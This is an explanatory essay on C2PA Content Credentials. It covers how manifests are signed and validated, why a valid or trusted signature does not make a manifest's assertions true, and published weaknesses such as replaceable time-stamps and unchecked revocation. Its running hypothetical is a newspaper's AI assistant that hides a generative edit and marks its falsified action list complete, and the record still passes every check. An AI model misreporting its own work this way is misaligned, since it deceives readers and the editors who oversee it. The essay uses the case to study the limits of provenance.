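# What a valid content-credential signature proves when an AI agent holds the signing authority

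## How a Content Credential is built, signed and checked

A Content Credential is a signed record of where a media file came from and what happened to it afterwards. The file can be a photograph, video, sound recording or document, and the record is usually stored inside it. Software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the record or the file since. The record is technically called a C2PA manifest, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard. Cameras, image editors, generative models and newsroom publishing systems can all produce manifests. An AI agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps with software tools on someone's behalf, can also produce them if it can use a signing key. What the agent's signature proves depends on exactly what the key signs.

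C2PA started work in early 2021 and released version 1.0 of the standard that December. By its own count, it had more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications in February 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.0, released in January 2024, made the largest change. It removed people and organisations from the core standard's list of "actors" and introduced a default list of certificate authorities for hardware and software. Version 2.1, eight months later, fixed the security holes that outsiders had published by then. The newest version is 2.4, released in April 2026, and the explainer that C2PA publishes with it is the easiest introduction. The full rules run to several hundred pages. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, describes each field and check.

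### Hashes, keys and certificates

Content Credentials rely mainly on two standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length, called a hash (256, 384 or 512 bits under C2PA's rules). Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has kept the hash can therefore tell later whether the data changed.

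A public-key signature relies on a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. Software with access to the private key computes a signature using only that key and the data being signed. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the data haven't changed.

To show whose key it is, a certificate authority signs a certificate, a short document that links the public key to a named holder for a limited period and for certain purposes. The authority has its own certificate, perhaps from a higher authority, and the chain continues until it reaches an authority that the checking software already accepts. A trust list is a collection of such authorities. C2PA maintains one for authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software signers. The checking software, which C2PA calls a validator,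 must include that list and should let users add others.

### From three edits to one signature

In this example, an AI assistant at a newspaper, the Courier, prepares a photograph for publication. The photographer used a C2PA-enabled camera, so the file arrives with a manifest signed by the camera. The assistant crops the picture, adjusts the colour, and uses a generative tool to remove a bystander and fill in the background. It then exports the result through the Courier's publishing software, which can sign with the newspaper's private key. In C2PA's terms, the software is the claim generator because it assembles the new manifest and produces the signature, and the newspaper is the signer because the key belongs to it.

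The three edits will share one manifest. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends making a manifest only at a significant event, such as first creation or export from an editing tool, partly because signing is slow and partly because fewer manifests are easier to check. So the software doesn't have to sign separately after the crop and the colour change, and it compiles the history at the end.

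It begins by writing the assertions. An assertion is one labelled statement about the file, such as a thumbnail, the make of the camera, or the list of actions someone performed. The list of actions has a fixed opening. Its first entry must be either `c2pa.created`, for new content, or `c2pa.opened`, for work that starts from an existing file. The Courier's list starts with `c2pa.opened`, which in turn has to point to an assertion about the file that the assistant opened. After that come the crop, the colour adjustment and the removal of the bystander. For the last of these there is a field, `digitalSourceType`, which identifies an action as the work of an AI system. (The standard also has an action with the tempting name `c2pa.removed`, but it concerns component files that someone takes out of a composite. A validator would reject a manifest that used it for a bystander and named no such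 file.)

The camera original is an ingredient, C2PA's word for an earlier file that went into the present one. When the publishing software adds it, the software must act as a validator, running the full set of checks on the original and writing the results into the ingredient assertion. It should also copy the camera's manifest into the new file. The new file normally doesn't include the original photograph. According to C2PA's explainer, a later reader therefore has the ingredient's manifest but not its image data, and can't repeat the comparison between the two. The reader has to rely on the result that the publishing software recorded.

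A standard manifest must also contain exactly one hard binding, an assertion that holds a hash of the finished file and so ties the manifest to that particular picture. Because the manifest is embedded in the same file, the hash has to leave it out. The simplest form of hard binding does this by specifying a range of bytes to skip, ideally only the range the manifest occupies. For JPEG and similar formats, C2PA prefers a variant that hashes the file's internal segments by name, but the principle is the same.

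Next the software hashes each assertion and lists its address and hash in a data structure called the claim. Despite its name, the claim is more like a table of contents, since the statements themselves are in the assertions. The claim also holds an identifier for this version of the file, the name of the claim generator and a pointer to the signature. C2PA attributes the assertions listed under `created_assertions` to the signer. An optional second list, `gathered_assertions`, holds material that other components or people supplied.

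The signer now uses the private key for the first time, to sign the claim together with a header that contains the certificate and names the signature algorithm. The signature covers the picture and the edit history indirectly, because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions and one of those assertions contains the hash of the picture. A signature of a few dozen or a few hundred bytes can therefore protect an hour of video.

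The software should then obtain a time-stamp if it can. It sends a hash computed from the finished signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service with its own certificate, which returns a signed token with the date and time. The authority does not need to see the photograph or the claim. The token proves that the signature existed at that time. The manifest can then remain valid after the signer's certificate expires, because the validator checks whether the certificate was in force on the day of signing. A manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when the certificate expires.

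Finally, the software puts the manifest in the file, next to the camera's manifest, in a container called the manifest store. For a JPEG, embedding actually starts before signing. The store has to come before the image data, so its size shifts everything behind it, and the software doesn't know that size exactly until the signature exists. It therefore embeds a dummy first, with zeros where the hashes will go and about 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature. It then works out the positions, fills in the real values, signs, and shrinks the padding to fit. A manifest can also be stored on a server. Anyone can strip out an embedded manifest, and for that case C2PA provides "soft bindings", invisible watermarks or content fingerprints that help software find a stored copy.

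### The honest manifest

A real manifest is mostly binary data under machine-readable labels. Put into words, the Courier's looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim generator | Courier Photo Desk, version 3.1 |
| Actions (created) | 1. `c2pa.opened`: the camera original<br>2. Crop<br>3. Colour adjustment<br>4. Edit: bystander removed at left, background filled in; `digitalSourceType`: generative AI<br>Software agent for 2 to 4: the Courier's AI assistant<br>All actions included: yes |
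| Ingredient (created) | The camera original, as parent of this file; camera manifest attached; no failures when checked on opening |
| Hard binding (created) | SHA-256 hash of the published JPEG, minus the manifest's own bytes |
| Alternative text (gathered) | A description for blind readers, typed in by the picture editor |
| Signature | Made with the Courier's key; certificate in the Courier's name, from an authority on the C2PA Trust List |
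| Time-stamp | 6 October 2026, 14:32 UTC, from an accepted time-stamping authority |

The manifest accurately records what happened. The assistant opened that file and made those three changes and no others, and the manifest identifies the invented part of the scene as the work of a generative model. The line "all actions included" corresponds to a real C2PA field, `allActionsIncluded`. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended that every list of actions state whether it is complete.

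### How a validator checks it

A reader opens the photograph in a browser or app that contains a validator. C2PA describes the phases of validation "in no particular order", so software makers can choose the order except where one step depends on the result of another. The steps below follow one sensible order.

1. **Find the manifest.** The last manifest in the store is the active one, here the Courier's, and the camera's stands before it. If the file has no store, the validator should try a few other places, such as a link in the web server's response or a neighbouring file that ends in `.c2pa`. Two stores in one JPEG count as none.
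2. **Read the claim.** There must be exactly one, with its required fields in place.
3. **Check the time-stamp.** The token has to match the signature and come from an authority on a separate list for time-stamping services. A faulty token does not sink the manifest. The validator ignores it and uses the present time instead.
4. **Check the certificate and the signature.** The validator follows the chain of certificates up to an authority it accepts, confirms that the certificate permits this kind of signing and was in force at the relevant time, and then tests the signature on the claim with the public key.
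5. **Look for revocation.** A certificate authority can withdraw a certificate early. The signing software may have attached a recent all-clear from the authority. If it has not, the validator can ask online, but it need not, because the query could reveal to an observer which file the reader is looking at.
6. **Check the assertions.** The validator recomputes the hash of every assertion and compares it with the entry in the claim. An assertion that the claim doesn't list is grounds for rejection, and so is a listed one that has gone missing without a record of its removal. The rules of form apply here too: one hard binding, at most one parent file, and `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened` in first place.
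7. **Check the ingredients.** The validator works back through the camera's manifest, and through any manifests behind that one, and compares its findings with the results that the Courier's software recorded. It leaves out the hash of the camera original, for want of the original.
8. **Check the picture.** The validator hashes the JPEG, skips the bytes that the hard binding excludes, and compares. If the binding excludes anything besides the manifest store, the validator reports that as well.

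The validator returns success, failure and informational codes, and derives an overall state from them. A manifest is "valid" when its form, hashes and signature pass the checks and its certificate was in force and not revoked. It is "trusted" when the certificate also traces back to an accepted authority. Neither status means that the assertions are true. Apps differ in how much of this they show the reader.

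The Courier's photograph passes all eight steps. If a prankster brightens the published picture in a program that ignores C2PA and leaves the old manifest in place, the file's hash no longer matches the hard binding, and step 8 fails with the code `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`. If he instead leaves the picture alone and deletes the fourth action, which records the generative edit, the hash of the actions assertion no longer matches the one in the claim, and step 6 fails. He can correct the hash in the claim, but that changes the claim, and step 4 fails because the signature belongs to the old one. To get past step 4, he has to sign the altered claim, which requires a private key. Unless he can use the Courier's key, the certificate will carry a different name.

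## What a signature check establishes and what it does not

Suppose the Courier's assistant handles the photograph as before but writes a different history. It crops the picture, adjusts the colour and removes the bystander with a generative tool. It lists only the crop and the colour adjustment, labels both as human edits, and keeps the line "all actions included: yes". The publishing software turns this list into assertions, hashes them and signs the claim with the newspaper's key. A reader's validator runs the same eight steps, and the photograph passes all of them.

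The prankster failed because he changed the record after the Courier had signed it. The assistant's false statement was already in the record when the software signed it, so every hash matches and the signature is valid.

### Well-formed, valid, trusted and true

C2PA defines three states for a manifest, each including the one before. A manifest is well-formed when it contains only the kinds of assertion its type allows, and its assertions and ingredients meet the specification's requirements for their kind. It is valid when it also has not been modified since signing, the signature passes the cryptographic test and was made within the certificate's validity period, and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. It is trusted when the certificate also traces back to an authority the validator accepts.

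A manifest can be valid without being trusted, because anyone can generate a key and issue themselves a certificate for it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a photo signed with a self-issued certificate, which fails the trust-list check.

C2PA defines three states for a manifest, well-formed, valid and trusted, and none of them means that the manifest is true. Here, a manifest is true when all its assertions match the facts. The Courier's dishonest manifest is well-formed because its list of actions opens correctly, points to the camera original and uses permitted action names. It is valid because nobody has changed it since the newspaper's key signed it, and trusted because the newspaper's certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA Trust List. But it is false, because its list of actions is marked as complete and omits the use of a generative tool to remove a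 person from the scene.

Validators raise no error because the rules for the list of actions concern the form of the opening action and component files, which leaves almost nothing to check for a crop or a colour adjustment. If the entry includes an icon for the software that did the work, the validator verifies the reference to the icon but not the work itself.

In its explainer, C2PA states that Content Credentials make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". They show only whether the data are well-formed, untampered, valid and trusted. Separately, C2PA says that provenance alone cannot settle whether a picture depicts the truth.

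The two disclaimers concern different kinds of statement, one about the file's history ("A generative tool removed a bystander") and the other about the world ("the minister stood alone on the steps"). A camera can accurately record that it captured a scene, even if somebody staged that scene. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for verifying images and video, explains that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event occurred, and that a validly signed history can omit the event under dispute.

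C2PA's vocabulary makes it easy to miss that a manifest with a valid signature can be dishonest. The explainer defines authenticity as a set of facts about digital content that software can cryptographically verify as untampered, and it describes a badge that tells the user a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Under this definition, a dishonest manifest is authentic if no one has altered it since it was signed.

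### From "the key says so" to "it is so"

Computer scientists distinguished verified statements from true ones long before content credentials existed. In 1992 Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber published a theory of authentication for computer networks, and in 1993 Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Gordon Plotkin published a formal calculus for the same kind of reasoning. They were working on access control, in which a computer that receives a request over a network must determine who is behind it and whether to grant it.

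In this theory a principal is anything that can be the source of a statement, including a person, an organisation, a machine or a cryptographic key. "Says" is a technical term. A key says whatever carries a signature that checks against it. One principal speaks for another if everything the first says counts as said by the second:

If *P* says *A*, and *P* speaks for *Q*, then *Q* says *A*.

Nothing in the logic leads from "*Q* says *A*" to *A* itself. That is deliberate, since otherwise anyone could open any file by asserting a right to it. The step needs a further premise, that *Q* is an authority on *A*, which means that if *Q* says *A*, then *A* is the case. (The 1993 calculus writes this as "*Q* controls *A*".)

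Let *A* be the statement "people made all the edits to this picture". A reader who starts from the Courier's manifest and wants to arrive at *A* has to reason like this:

1. The Courier's key says *A*. The validator has confirmed that the signature fits the claim and that the claim contains the hash of the assertion.
2. The certificate authority says that this key speaks for the Courier. That is the content of the certificate.
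3. The certificate authority is an authority on which keys speak for whom. The reader's software assumes this by having the authority on its trust list.
4. Therefore the key speaks for the Courier.
5. Therefore the Courier says *A*.
6. The Courier is an authority on *A*.
7. Therefore *A*.

A "trusted" result establishes only that the Courier says *A*. To infer *A* from that, the reader also needs the premise that the Courier is an authority on *A*, which the validator does not support. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A valid signature shows which key signed the metadata and that nobody has modified it, but not whether the assertions are true.

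The trust list supplies a premise about authority, but only about who holds which key. C2PA says its trust model concerns trust in a signer's identity. In the accompanying diagram, the consumer is outside the model and uses that identity, "along with other trust signals", to decide whether the assertions are true. A "trusted" signer is therefore not necessarily reliable about edits, because a certificate authority that vouches for a newspaper's name knows nothing about its photo desk.

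A signer's authority also varies from statement to statement. If nobody else can use its key, the Courier can hardly be wrong that it is issuing a picture under its own name, because signing the picture is how it does that. To be an authority on the edits, it needs a process that tracks what was done to the file and records it accurately. Conventional editing software can do both easily, since the program that performs a crop can record it in the same step. When an AI agent writes the assertions, neither is guaranteed. The newspaper might also be reliable about crops but unreliable about generative fills, even though one signature covers both.

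A signer sometimes vouches for edits that nobody recorded. C2PA gives the example of a picture that someone crops in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then opens in one that supports them. According to C2PA, the next signer "implicitly attests" to the crop, and readers can still trust the file based on their trust in that signer. In terms of the logic, readers must then accept the signer as an authority on a change it may have no record of.

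### What a validator can test for itself

The validator can test some statements in a manifest, so the reader does not have to take them on trust. For the rest, the reader has to trust whoever made the statement, and that is not always the Courier.

| Statement in the Courier's manifest | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The published JPEG has this hash | The validator's own computation |
| The assertions have these hashes | The validator's own computation |
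| The camera's key signed the camera's manifest | The validator's own computation |
| The camera original matched its manifest when the software opened it | The Courier's word |
| This key belongs to the Courier | The certificate authority's word |
| The signature existed at 14:32 UTC on 6 October | The time-stamping authority's word |
| The picture came from a camera sensor | The word of whoever holds the camera's key |
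| These edits took place, and no others | The Courier's word |
| People, not a generative model, made the edits | The Courier's word |

The validator can test only statements about how pieces of data it has relate to each other. For example, it can compare the picture with the hash. Captures and edits are past events, and the manifest contains only a description of them. The validator can check that description for missing fields, but this doesn't establish that the events happened as described.

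A reader can sometimes check the description against evidence from outside the signature. C2PA's example of a camera manifest includes a thumbnail of the original. If the Courier's camera added one, a reader could see the bystander in it and notice that he is missing from the published picture. Validation does not include that comparison, so someone has to think of making it.

Forensic detectors, another possibility, look for traces of synthesis in the pixels and need no manifest, but their accuracy depends heavily on what has happened to the file since. In results collected by Jia and colleagues, one detector, DRCT, scored 89.6% overall on a benchmark of real-world images but 64.3% on the images that had been digitised a second time. A detector's result might justify a closer look at the Courier's picture, but it could not show who edited the picture or with whose permission.

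### How much a signed statement is worth

Most signers fall between perfect authorities and worthless ones, so a numerical example is useful. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose 90% of a newspaper's pictures have no AI edits. A reader who knows nothing else about a picture should believe with probability 0.9 that it has none. Suppose also that the process that writes the newspaper's manifests puts "human edits only" on 99% of the pictures without AI edits and on 30% of the pictures with them.

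Take 1,000 pictures. Of the 900 without AI edits, 891 carry the words, and of the 100 with AI edits, 30 carry them. A reader who sees the words is looking at one of 921 pictures, and the probability that the words are true is

891 / (891 + 30) ≈ 0.967.

The statement raises the reader's belief that the picture has no AI edits from 0.9 to about 0.97. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The odds start at 9 to 1, and the statement is 3.3 times as likely on a picture without AI edits as on one with them (0.99 divided by 0.30), so the odds rise to 29.7 to 1.

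Now suppose that the process writes "human edits only" on all 1,000 pictures. The words are true of 900 of them, so the reader's belief stays at 0.9. If the process instead writes the words falsely on only 1% of the AI-edited pictures, belief rises to 891/892, or about 0.999. The manifests in all three cases can carry equally valid signatures from the same key. The cases differ in how often the process writes the words on AI-edited pictures, which the validator cannot observe.

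The signature is still useful because without it, anyone could add the words to any picture, and the reader wouldn't know whose error rates to apply. A reader who knows something about the Courier's process can use that knowledge when the words are signed. Other readers learn where the words came from but have to guess at the 30%.

Even a known error rate can mislead, because it is an average. The 30 falsely labelled pictures might include every AI-edited picture of a politician and hardly any of a flower show. The label would then be nearly worthless on pictures of politicians, even though the figure for the whole newspaper is still 0.97. Jia and colleagues recommend assessing one bounded claim at a time, without a universal trust score, and matching the response to the harm a mistake would do. A probability of 0.97 may be high enough for a picture of a flower show, where a mistake would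 do little harm.

### Do the integrity checks themselves hold?

So far we have assumed that a "trusted" result shows that the Courier's key signed this manifest and that the file has not changed since. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and found it less well founded than C2PA suggests. The study is a preprint, posted in April 2026 and revised in June. Nine of its eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Neal Krawetz, of the forensics firm Hacker Factor, has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, and Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency.

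UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the announcement of a February talk, describes a study of version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme. The researchers assessed the specification's rules on time-stamps, validation, trust and privacy, and ran sample files through several public validators. They also examined the Google Pixel 10, a phone that C2PA lists as conforming at the highest assurance level, and carried out what they describe as the first formal-methods analysis of the C2PA protocols.

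In such an analysis, researchers describe a protocol's messages symbolically and assume an attacker who can intercept, replace and recombine them but cannot break the cryptography. A program, here the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, then works out what else must have happened given what one honest party has seen. The two sides "agree" on certain values if the validator's acceptance of them implies that the claim generator used the same ones. The analysis found strong agreement on the assertions but none on the trusted time-stamp.

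Golaszewski and colleagues also judge C2PA against five goals in a summary for policymakers. C2PA's own two goals are that a conforming validator can detect tampering with the manifest and can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hard binding covers. They add three that they consider essential for any provenance system. The generator and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, validators with the same rules and trust lists should agree with one another, and a change to any bit of the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five, though the findings behind this conclusion vary considerably in severity.

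The signature protects the picture and its history, and the time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Anyone with a copy of the file can therefore replace the time-stamp. The researchers did this with a sample image, and Verify, a checking tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, displayed the altered date without indicating that it might not be the original.

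An honest time-stamping authority attests only to the current time, so a substitute token from such an authority can make a signature look more recent than it is, but not older. The token proves that the Courier had signed by the stated time, not that it signed at that moment. Version 2.3 lets the signer include its own claimed time in the signed data, but the field is optional. The validator's check of that field is also optional and only tests whether the claimed time is later than the time-stamp, so a substitute token with a later time passes.

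Removing the token altogether can do more harm, because a genuine manifest then stops being valid once its certificate has expired. These weaknesses make a file's date less reliable, but they don't compromise the integrity of its history, since they don't let anyone change a pixel or an edit entry unnoticed. The authors propose putting the evidence about time into a signed assertion.

A hard binding can exclude parts of the file other than the manifest. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS location in one of these excluded parts. Researchers changed the location in one of the phone's photographs, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

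This limits the integrity guarantee, but it is consistent with C2PA's definition, which calls a file valid if the portions covered by the content bindings are unmodified. The validator reports extra exclusions as information, not as a failure. This becomes a problem when an app shows an unprotected location next to a sign that the photograph has passed. C2PA allows exclusions for privacy, so that someone can remove a location later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues would instead protect the whole file and handle such removals with additional signatures.

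A C2PA manifest can count as valid even if its signing key has been revoked, which affects the integrity guarantee itself. The online query about revocation is optional, and a validator that skips it returns a code for "skipped". The manifest can still count as valid because the definition requires only that the validator has not found a revocation.

Golaszewski and colleagues illustrate the result with a Nikon Z6 III camera that Adam Horshack had used to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

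If the prankster has a compromised key that validators still accept, he can sign his altered version under the Courier's name and get past every step that stopped him before. Integrity survives in a narrow sense, because the file has not changed since the last signature. But the reader wanted to know that it had not changed since the Courier signed it, and that depends on whether only the Courier can sign with the key. The paper therefore counts unchecked revocation as defeating all five goals.

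It probably also explains why their verdict became harsher. In February, the UMBC announcement still stated that C2PA "achieves its limited goal that assertions of provenance are tamper-evident". The two judgments are consistent if the first was made on the assumption that only the signer can use the key, because tampering with the history then remains detectable.

C2PA made the query optional to protect readers' privacy. The alternative is a downloadable list of all the certificates that an authority has revoked. C2PA bars signing software from using such lists because they can take a long time to fetch. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the lists protect privacy better, which is plausible, since a validator that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate it is checking. They are right that a guarantee about a key is incomplete if checking that the key is still good is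 optional. But stricter checking would not catch the Courier's dishonest manifest, because the newspaper's own software signed it with the newspaper's own key, and nobody has revoked the certificate.

An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Such failures have been attributed partly to expired certificates. C2PA promised in an older security document that manifests "can be validated indefinitely", even after the signing credentials expire, but this is true only of manifests with an accepted time-stamp, which is optional.

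Expiry causes false alarms but does not let forgeries through. The file remains intact, but the reader can no longer show that it is. This is a serious problem for archives. Golaszewski and colleagues point to US rules that require officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain financial records for 25 months.

The researchers found images that one widely used validation tool marked as valid and another marked as invalid. Tools also gave conflicting results about whether an image was AI-generated. The researchers blame missing version information, rules that are too lenient (for instance, they let validators ignore malformed fields), and a certification process that relies largely on companies' own reports.

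Version 2.3 still contains at least one passage that careful programmers could implement differently. The definitions allow a manifest to be valid but not trusted, but the signature-checking procedure requires the validator to reject a claim if its certificate does not lead to an accepted authority, and to run the cryptographic test only on claims it has not yet rejected. A program that follows this procedure exactly will never report a manifest with a self-made certificate as valid, while one written from the definitions will. This difference doesn't help anyone forge a signature, but it means that a "valid" result depends partly on the tool, and a reader who uses only one tool has no way to notice.

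C2PA does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, which C2PA released the same month as the study, addresses none of their concerns. The summary's examples show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers consider C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

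## Whose statement a signed manifest is

A "trusted" result lets a reader conclude that the Courier says people made all the edits, but nobody at the Courier may ever have thought so. In the dishonest version of the example, the AI assistant wrote the list of actions, the publishing software signed it, and the picture editor who had asked for the photograph may never have seen the list. Asking "who signed it?" conflates at least five parties.

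### Five parties behind one signature

| Party | In the example | Where the manifest names it |
|---|---|---|
| Signer: holds the private key | The Courier | In the certificate, always |
| Claim generator: the software that assembles and signs the manifest | Courier Photo Desk 3.1 | In the claim, always |
| Operator: the organisation that runs the software | The Courier | Nowhere, unless it is also the signer or someone adds an optional assertion |
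| User: the person who gave the instruction | The picture editor | Nowhere, unless someone adds an optional assertion |
| Agent: the AI system that chose the words | The Courier's AI assistant | In an action's `softwareAgent` field, if someone fills it in |

By default, a manifest names a key's owner and a piece of software. C2PA requires the claim generator's entry to describe the hardware or software that generated the claim.

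In this example, the Courier is both signer and operator, but the two can be different organisations. A certificate identifies whose key it is, but not whose computer used the key or on whose orders. According to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft add-on standard for naming people and organisations, the C2PA signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware. If the Courier had bought its photo software from a company that signs with its own key, the certificate would name that company, and the newspaper might not appear in the manifest. If the Courier instead let an outside agency run the software with the newspaper's key, the certificate would still name the Courier.

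### How the specification has drawn the line

Before version 2.0, the C2PA standard based trust on the identity of the "actor" associated with the signing key. A manifest could also include Verifiable Credentials (digitally signed statements about a person or organisation) for the individuals who helped create the assertions.

Version 2.0 removed those credentials, the `actors` field in the list of actions, and the identified humans in the metadata about assertions. It also allowed only one claim generator per claim and required that generator to be the signer. This suits a camera with its own key but works badly for a newspaper, which is not a program and so cannot be the claim generator.

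In version 2.2, from May 2025, C2PA clarified the two roles by stating that the claim generator produces the signature "on behalf of the signer, using the signer's signing credential". Version 2.3 has the same wording. The core standard has not reintroduced statements about who created the content, which C2PA's explainer for version 2.4 mentions as something that others may add.

The newer wording describes the Courier's situation better, but "on behalf of" appears in the specification, not in the manifest. The claim has no required field for recording that the Courier authorised Photo Desk to sign, who at the newspaper decided this, or which kinds of picture the permission covers. A reader has to infer the permission from the fact that the software could use the key.

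### Created and gathered assertions

C2PA separates the signer's own statements from other people's mainly by dividing the claim's assertions into two lists, created and gathered. It attributes only the created assertions to the signer, although the signature protects both lists equally against tampering.

A signature can cover a statement that the signer doesn't make. C2PA gives the example of a photograph's location. If the GPS position is only in the file's ordinary metadata, the signer isn't responsible for its accuracy, even though the hard binding covers it. The signer does assert that the position is right if the claim generator copies it into a metadata assertion and lists that assertion as created.

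C2PA's example of gathered material is information that a human enters. In the honest manifest, therefore, the alternative text that the picture editor typed is not the newspaper's statement, while the edit history that the AI assistant compiled is. This division makes more sense in a trust model built around products than in one that treats a newspaper as an institution whose staff speak for it, because an outsider can examine how a program records a crop but not what a person will type into it. By that reasoning, an AI agent's text should also count as gathered, since the agent composes it afresh each time and inspecting the software won't show what it will write next.

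C2PA's definition instead depends on whether the assertion came from the claim generator or from another component in the workflow. If the assistant is built into Photo Desk, its text comes from the claim generator, and the software should list it as created. If the assistant is a separate service that sends its list of actions to Photo Desk, the text comes from another component, and the software should list it as gathered. Whether the newspaper vouches for the text therefore depends on how engineers divided up the software, even if the same model writes the same words in both cases.

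Until version 2.3, edit histories had to be created assertions. Claim generators can now include them as gathered assertions instead, so the Courier can choose either type for its assistant's false list of edits.

If Photo Desk lists the assertion that people made all the edits as created, the Courier is making that assertion. This raises the previous section's question of whether the Courier is an authority on edits, and the answer now depends on the assistant.

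If Photo Desk lists an assertion as gathered, the Courier signs the manifest without making that assertion itself. The created list is only required to contain a hard binding, so the newspaper could be vouching for little more than that the manifest belongs with the picture. Nobody else vouches for the rest, and an entry in the gathered list has no field for naming the component that supplied the assertion.

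For text that nobody at the newspaper has reviewed, "gathered" is the more accurate label. It also lets a signer easily publish a history without vouching for it. A validator can't tell whether the signer chose the right label, because nothing in the finished file independently shows where the text came from.

### "The newspaper says" and "the agent, for the newspaper, says"

The 1992 theory by Lampson and colleagues has a notation for the information that the gathered list leaves out. It allows compound principals, and one way to form them is quoting. For two principals *P* and *Q*, "*P* quoting *Q*" is written *P* | *Q*, and

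(*P* | *Q*) says *A* means *P* says (*Q* says *A*).

Let *C* be the Courier, *G* the assistant, and *A* once again the statement that people made all the edits. Then the following are four different situations:

| Form | In words | What a reader needs in order to conclude *A* |
|---|---|---|
| *C* says *A* | The newspaper says so | The Courier is an authority on the edits |
| (*C* \| *G*) says *A* | The newspaper reports that its assistant says so | The Courier is an authority on what the assistant said, and the assistant is an authority on the edits |
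| (*G* \| *C*) says *A* | The assistant reports that the newspaper says so | The assistant is an authority on what the newspaper says, and the Courier is an authority on the edits |
| (*G* for *C*) says *A* | The assistant says so on the newspaper's behalf, with its permission | The pair, as a pair, is an authority on the edits |

In the second row, the newspaper can be entirely right even if *A* is false, because it has committed itself only to a report. A gathered edit history has nearly the same form, with "some component" in place of *G*.

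The third row proves little by itself because anyone can quote anyone. The theory requires a delegation to get from there to the fourth row. The Courier has to state that when the assistant quotes it, the assistant is speaking for it, and the assistant has to accept that role.

Because the resulting principal, "*G* for *C*", is different from *C*, an access-control system can give an assistant fewer rights than the person it works for. A reader could treat a manifest the same way, accepting the Courier's word on any edit but the word of "the assistant for the Courier" only on crops.

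She loses that option when the assistant gets its text signed with the newspaper's own key, which is like giving an assistant the boss's password instead of its own login. She can then conclude only that the Courier says *A*, and *G* no longer figures in her reasoning.

People who design access to online services have run into the same problem with AI agents. The usual standard there is OAuth, which lets software act on a user's account within set limits. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft proposal, describes a long-standing gap: there is no single, interoperable way to state that one party received an authorisation and another is now using it on that party's behalf. In the draft's example, Alice has an AI agent book a business trip. The credential that *OAuth Actor Profile* proposes keeps Alice as its subject and lists the agent separately as the actor, even as the request passes from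 her employer's systems to those of the booking company. A C2PA claim has one signer and no second place of this kind. (The agent could have its own certificate, which is a matter for the rules on certification.)

### What `softwareAgent` and `humanOversightLevel` record

The manifest has optional fields that might restore *G*, the obvious one being `softwareAgent`. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4, lists this field among the minimum contents of the opening action for an AI-generated file. However, the paper is intended as guidance, and one of its examples omits the field.

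In the white paper's examples, the software agent field names the tool that performed the action. For an AI-generated picture, the tool is "Fabrikam Text2Image", version 3.5. For a picture that a person has retouched, it is "Fabrikam Studio", and the entry also includes the source type for human edits. Neither entry names who decided on the action or who wrote the entry.

In the Courier's honest manifest, the assistant both made the edits and described them. If the assistant instead operates an ordinary editing program, the program performs the crop, while the assistant chooses and describes it. An entry that names only the program would be accurate, but it would look the same as if a person had been using the program.

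The other candidate, `humanOversightLevel`, belongs to an AI disclosure assertion that is new in version 2.4. C2PA describes it as a structured signal of how far humans were involved in generating the content, and gives "prompt_guided" as an example value. The field is optional (only the type of model is mandatory), and it records the degree of involvement without identifying the human. It also concerns how the picture was made, so a high level of oversight would be a correct entry even if an editor had closely guided a generative fill but never looked at the manifest.

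The instruction itself would perhaps be the most informative record. The white paper explains how a claim generator can store a prompt in the manifest as an ingredient, marked as an input to the AI system. If the picture editor wrote "crop this and fix the colour" and the assistant removed the bystander on its own initiative, anyone who compared the stored prompt with the picture could see the discrepancy. C2PA reasonably warns that prompts can contain personal information and says that software makers should get the author's consent. But the editor doesn't sign the prompt, so its wording is again the claim generator's report.

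All of these entries have that weakness. If the assistant supplies the assertions, it also supplies the markers meant to reveal its part in them. The reader gets "*C* says that *G* did this", and the assistant may have written that sentence too. She wants the marker so that she can judge the process that wrote it, but she can't trust the marker more than she trusts that process.

The markers still have some value. An entry that names the AI assistant is probably true, because few newspapers would gain by falsely stating that an assistant had edited a photograph, though someone who wanted to discredit a genuine picture might. A reader can infer little from a missing entry, because it could mean either that a person edited the picture or that the assistant did and its role was concealed. Photo Desk could make the entries more reliable by filling in `softwareAgent` from the account that made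 the request and ignoring what the assistant wrote there, but a reader couldn't tell from the field which method the software had used.

### A second signature, from a named person or organisation

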